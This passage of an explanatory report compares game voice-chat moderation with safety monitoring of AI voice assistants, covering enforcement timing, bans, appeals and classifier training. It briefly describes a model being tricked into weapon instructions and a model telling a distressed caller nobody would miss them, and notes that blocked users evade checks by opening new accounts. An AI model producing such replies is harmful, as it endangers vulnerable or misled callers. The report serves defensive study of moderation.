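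| Call of Duty, spring 2023 | About 30% fewer later reports after a quick penalty than after a slow one | Caltech and Activision researchers |

These figures are consistent with each other, but several have other possible explanations. A muted player cannot reoffend by voice, so fewer repeat offenders need not mean that attitudes have changed. The count of violations would also fall if players learned to phrase abuse in ways the software misses. Reports from other players are a more independent measure, though people may report less once they expect software to catch abuse.

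The companies' figures for how many players still hear abuse are also inconsistent. For the first two months of ToxMod in Call of Duty, Olaizola Rosenblat's synopsis gives a drop of about 50% in players exposed to severe abuse, but the main text gives 25% to 33% less exposure to toxicity. For Modern Warfare III, Activision reported a drop of about 50%, but GamesBeat's *How ToxMod’s AI impacted toxicity in Call of Duty voice chat* gives 25%. The higher figures may cover only severe abuse.

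Li and colleagues studied a period before ToxMod, when human moderators reviewed complaints from players. Offenders received penalties anywhere from the day of the complaint to two weeks later. In the week after their penalty, voice offenders penalized within three days drew about 30% fewer reports than those penalized after seven days or more.

Stricter penalties did not reduce reports any more than milder ones did, but they caused a larger drop in play. Voice offenders played on 21% fewer days after stricter penalties and 7% fewer after milder ones.

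Moderators did not choose at random whom to penalize first. They may have started with the most blatant cases, and those players may have responded differently. Li and colleagues adjusted for nine gameplay statistics, such as shooting accuracy, but none measures how bad the offense was. The study also can't show whether a warning after 15 seconds works better than one after an hour, because its "quick" penalties took up to three days.

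In Modulate's trial with Activision, about half of all voice infractions came from first-time offenders. Punishing known offenders can prevent these infractions only by making other players more careful.

### When the AI system is the speaker

When a voice assistant says something harmful on a call, the words come from the provider's own model. Penalizing the user makes sense if they worked to obtain those words, for example by tricking the model into explaining how to make a weapon. But if the model tells a distressed caller that nobody would miss them, suspending the caller's account would punish the victim. The provider instead has to fix the model or its safeguards, perhaps by retraining the model, changing its instructions or withdrawing it.

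Repairing a model can work better than deterring players, because Activision has to influence millions of people separately, while a provider that fixes its model changes every later conversation. Until the model is fixed, the same fault can reach every user. According to OpenAI, more than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT using features such as Voice and Dictation. If one in a million of them heard a seriously harmful reply, that would be more than 150 people a week.

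A provider also can't rely on complaints to find the problem. Players had reported only one in five of the offenses that Call of Duty's voice moderation detected. A caller who wanted forbidden instructions has even less reason to report receiving them.

Game companies' reasons for letting speech through apply less strongly to AI. A turn-based model often produces its reply as text seconds before the user hears it, and checking text costs far less than analyzing audio. GPT-Live has a shorter lead, which makes it closer to game voice chat, but its provider still controls one of the two speakers, which no game company does.

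### Harm from hearing, from use and from repetition

Some speech harms people as soon as they hear it. Modulate and Rockstar Games, which makes Grand Theft Auto, sampled 20,000 players and scored how angry their voices sounded. Players who had shared a session with an abusive speaker in the previous five minutes had anger scores up to 50% higher. This is a correlation, and angry players may also provoke abuse, but it suggests that the effect appears long before a moderator could review a recording. A voice model's cruel reply to someone considering suicide could do far more harm, faster. Only a check before playback, or a very fast cutoff, can reduce this kind of harm. Moderators who act later can still offer the person support and keep the model from repeating the reply to someone else.

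Other speech does harm only when somebody uses the information, so the time available to act depends on the task. A caller who hears the wrong dose of a medicine may take it within a minute. Someone trying to make a weapon needs materials and will probably have more questions. A provider that reviews a call the same evening can suspend the account before the next call, or send a correction to an honest caller who received bad advice. It can't delete what the caller remembers or has recorded, so suspension helps most when the dangerous task takes many steps and hardly at all when one sentence is enough to carry it out.

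Harm by repetition leaves the most room for later action. Suppose each of *n* calls adds the same amount of harm and the provider steps in effectively after call *k*. The share of the harm it prevents is:

(*n* − *k*) / *n*

If a lonely user would have called on 30 evenings, acting after the third call prevents 90% of the harm. If there is only one call, *n* and *k* are both 1, and acting afterwards prevents none of the harm. Dependence may deepen with time, in which case the formula understates the value of acting early.

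The right action depends on who is causing the repetition. If a fraudster is using a voice agent to call one victim after another, suspending the fraudster protects the next victim. But suspension could badly hurt a user who has come to depend on the assistant, so it would be safer to guide the model's later replies to them.

### What AI providers do after a call

OpenAI applies the same monitoring, review and enforcement to GPT-Live as to its text models, and also uses the monitoring to measure how common violations are. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, classifiers, reasoning models and lists of known material flag an account or conversation, and trained staff then assess it in context.

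For biological and chemical risks, OpenAI can act against the person behind the misuse, as well as end calls and degrade the service for repeated abuse. The system card does not describe the degraded service. Slower replies would at least leave time for a blocking check.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, also uses a person's record to decide how closely to check later requests. *Our Approach to User Safety* says the company may temporarily make its detection more sensitive for users who repeatedly break the rules, and relax it after a period with few or no violations. When a classifier detects a likely attempt at misuse, Anthropic can also add instructions to steer Claude's response, according to *Building safeguards for Claude*.

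As with OpenAI's delayed replies for suspicious users, most callers would not notice an extra check applied only to people with a record of abuse. If 1% of callers had such a record and the check took 500 ms, the average delay across all callers would rise by 5 ms. But the check would not protect anyone from a first offense, and repeat offenders could avoid it by changing accounts. In its guidance on safety checks, OpenAI warns developers that a blocked user may open a new account.

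Anthropic publishes figures on its bans but doesn't separate voice from text. Its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, up from 690,000 a year earlier (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2025). Users filed 398,000 appeals in the 2026 period, and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans, which is about 11% of appeals (up from 3% a year earlier) and 0.4% of bans. The share of mistaken bans could be higher, because most banned users did not appeal. The GPT-Live card doesn't include these counts.

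Enforcement can also include reports to outside organizations. In the same six months, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a US organization that collects reports of child abuse. Most concerned images that matched known abuse material, but 193 concerned problems such as grooming, trafficking or imminent risk to a child.

### When waiting for a better verdict is worthwhile

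Slower review can be more accurate because the reviewer has the whole exchange. For example, "I'm going to kill you" is an ordinary remark in a shooting game but a threat in many other conversations. Roblox's voice safety lead, Hannes Heikinheimo, said in the same conference talk that machines are more consistent in clear cases, while people are better at rare and borderline ones. Waiting therefore helps with only some cases. Human review of a plain slur may delay action without making the decision much more accurate.

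Review also requires people to listen to the abuse. *Challenges in Moderating Disruptive Player Behavior in Online Competitive Action Games* (2024) lists the comfort of human moderators among the difficulties that earlier research overlooked.

Judging a conversation accurately the next day does not help the person who heard it. A player can mute a stranger and may not care what the stranger thinks, but someone who trusts a voice assistant may act on its answer or be hurt by a cruel remark.

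An operator can weigh accuracy against delay by asking how certain it needs to be before acting. Let *C* be the cost of acting by mistake and *H* the harm that the action would prevent if the violation were real. Acting is worthwhile when the probability of a violation exceeds:

*C* / (*C* + *H*)

If interrupting a harmful reply would prevent 20 times as much harm as a mistaken interruption would cause, the operator should interrupt whenever the probability that the reply is harmful exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. A mistaken permanent ban might cause four times as much harm as a correct one would prevent, which would raise the threshold to 80%. Waiting gives the reviewer more evidence but leaves less harm to prevent, because the listener has already suffered part of it.

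This favors a quick, reversible action followed by a slower decision about anything lasting, the same division suggested for GPT-Live's speculative and final transcripts. Olaizola Rosenblat gives a fictional example in which an extremist recruiter befriends a 13-year-old in a game, and the software temporarily restricts the recruiter's communication while a moderator reviews the recording.

### How review trains the faster classifier

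Slow checks can also help train fast ones. Roblox began with almost no labeled recordings, so its engineers built a pipeline that cut speech at the silences, transcribed each piece and ran the company's text filter on the transcript. This would have been too slow and expensive to do for every conversation, so they used the results as training labels for a small classifier that works directly on sound. One version also learned from a larger model, a method called distillation, and took half as long to process each second of speech as the slowest of the three early versions.

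Human reviewers supplied more reliable labels. Moderators already deciding abuse complaints provided the examples for testing the first classifier. By 2026 Roblox was training its published model on 29,000 hours of speech labeled by people and 250,000 hours labeled by machines. When a user wins an appeal, Roblox adds the corrected example to the data. It also gives several moderators the same examples. If they agree less than 80% of the time, Roblox treats the rule or the moderators' training as unclear.

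The published model's recall rose from 30.9% in the first version to 59.1% in the second, according to Roblox's *Launching More Languages for Our Open-Source Voice Safety Model* (2025). The third version reached 61% while covering 22 more languages. On the languages it shares with the second version, recall improved by 14% in relative terms.

A classifier trained only on flagged speech would not learn from violations that both it and the users had missed, because reviewers would never hear them. Morrier and colleagues' algorithm reduces this problem by monitoring some players when its estimate is uncertain, even if they seem unlikely to offend. An AI provider could likewise review a random sample of unflagged calls, if its privacy rules allow.

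Reviewers of AI calls can also mark the first sentence at which a reply became unsafe. Streaming classifiers such as SentGuard need these labels, so reviewing a call after it ends can reduce how much unsafe speech later callers hear. Retraining a classifier takes time. Roblox is exploring software that turns users' reports into temporary rules, and a voice provider could similarly search each transcript for a newly discovered attack phrase until the next version of the classifier is ready.
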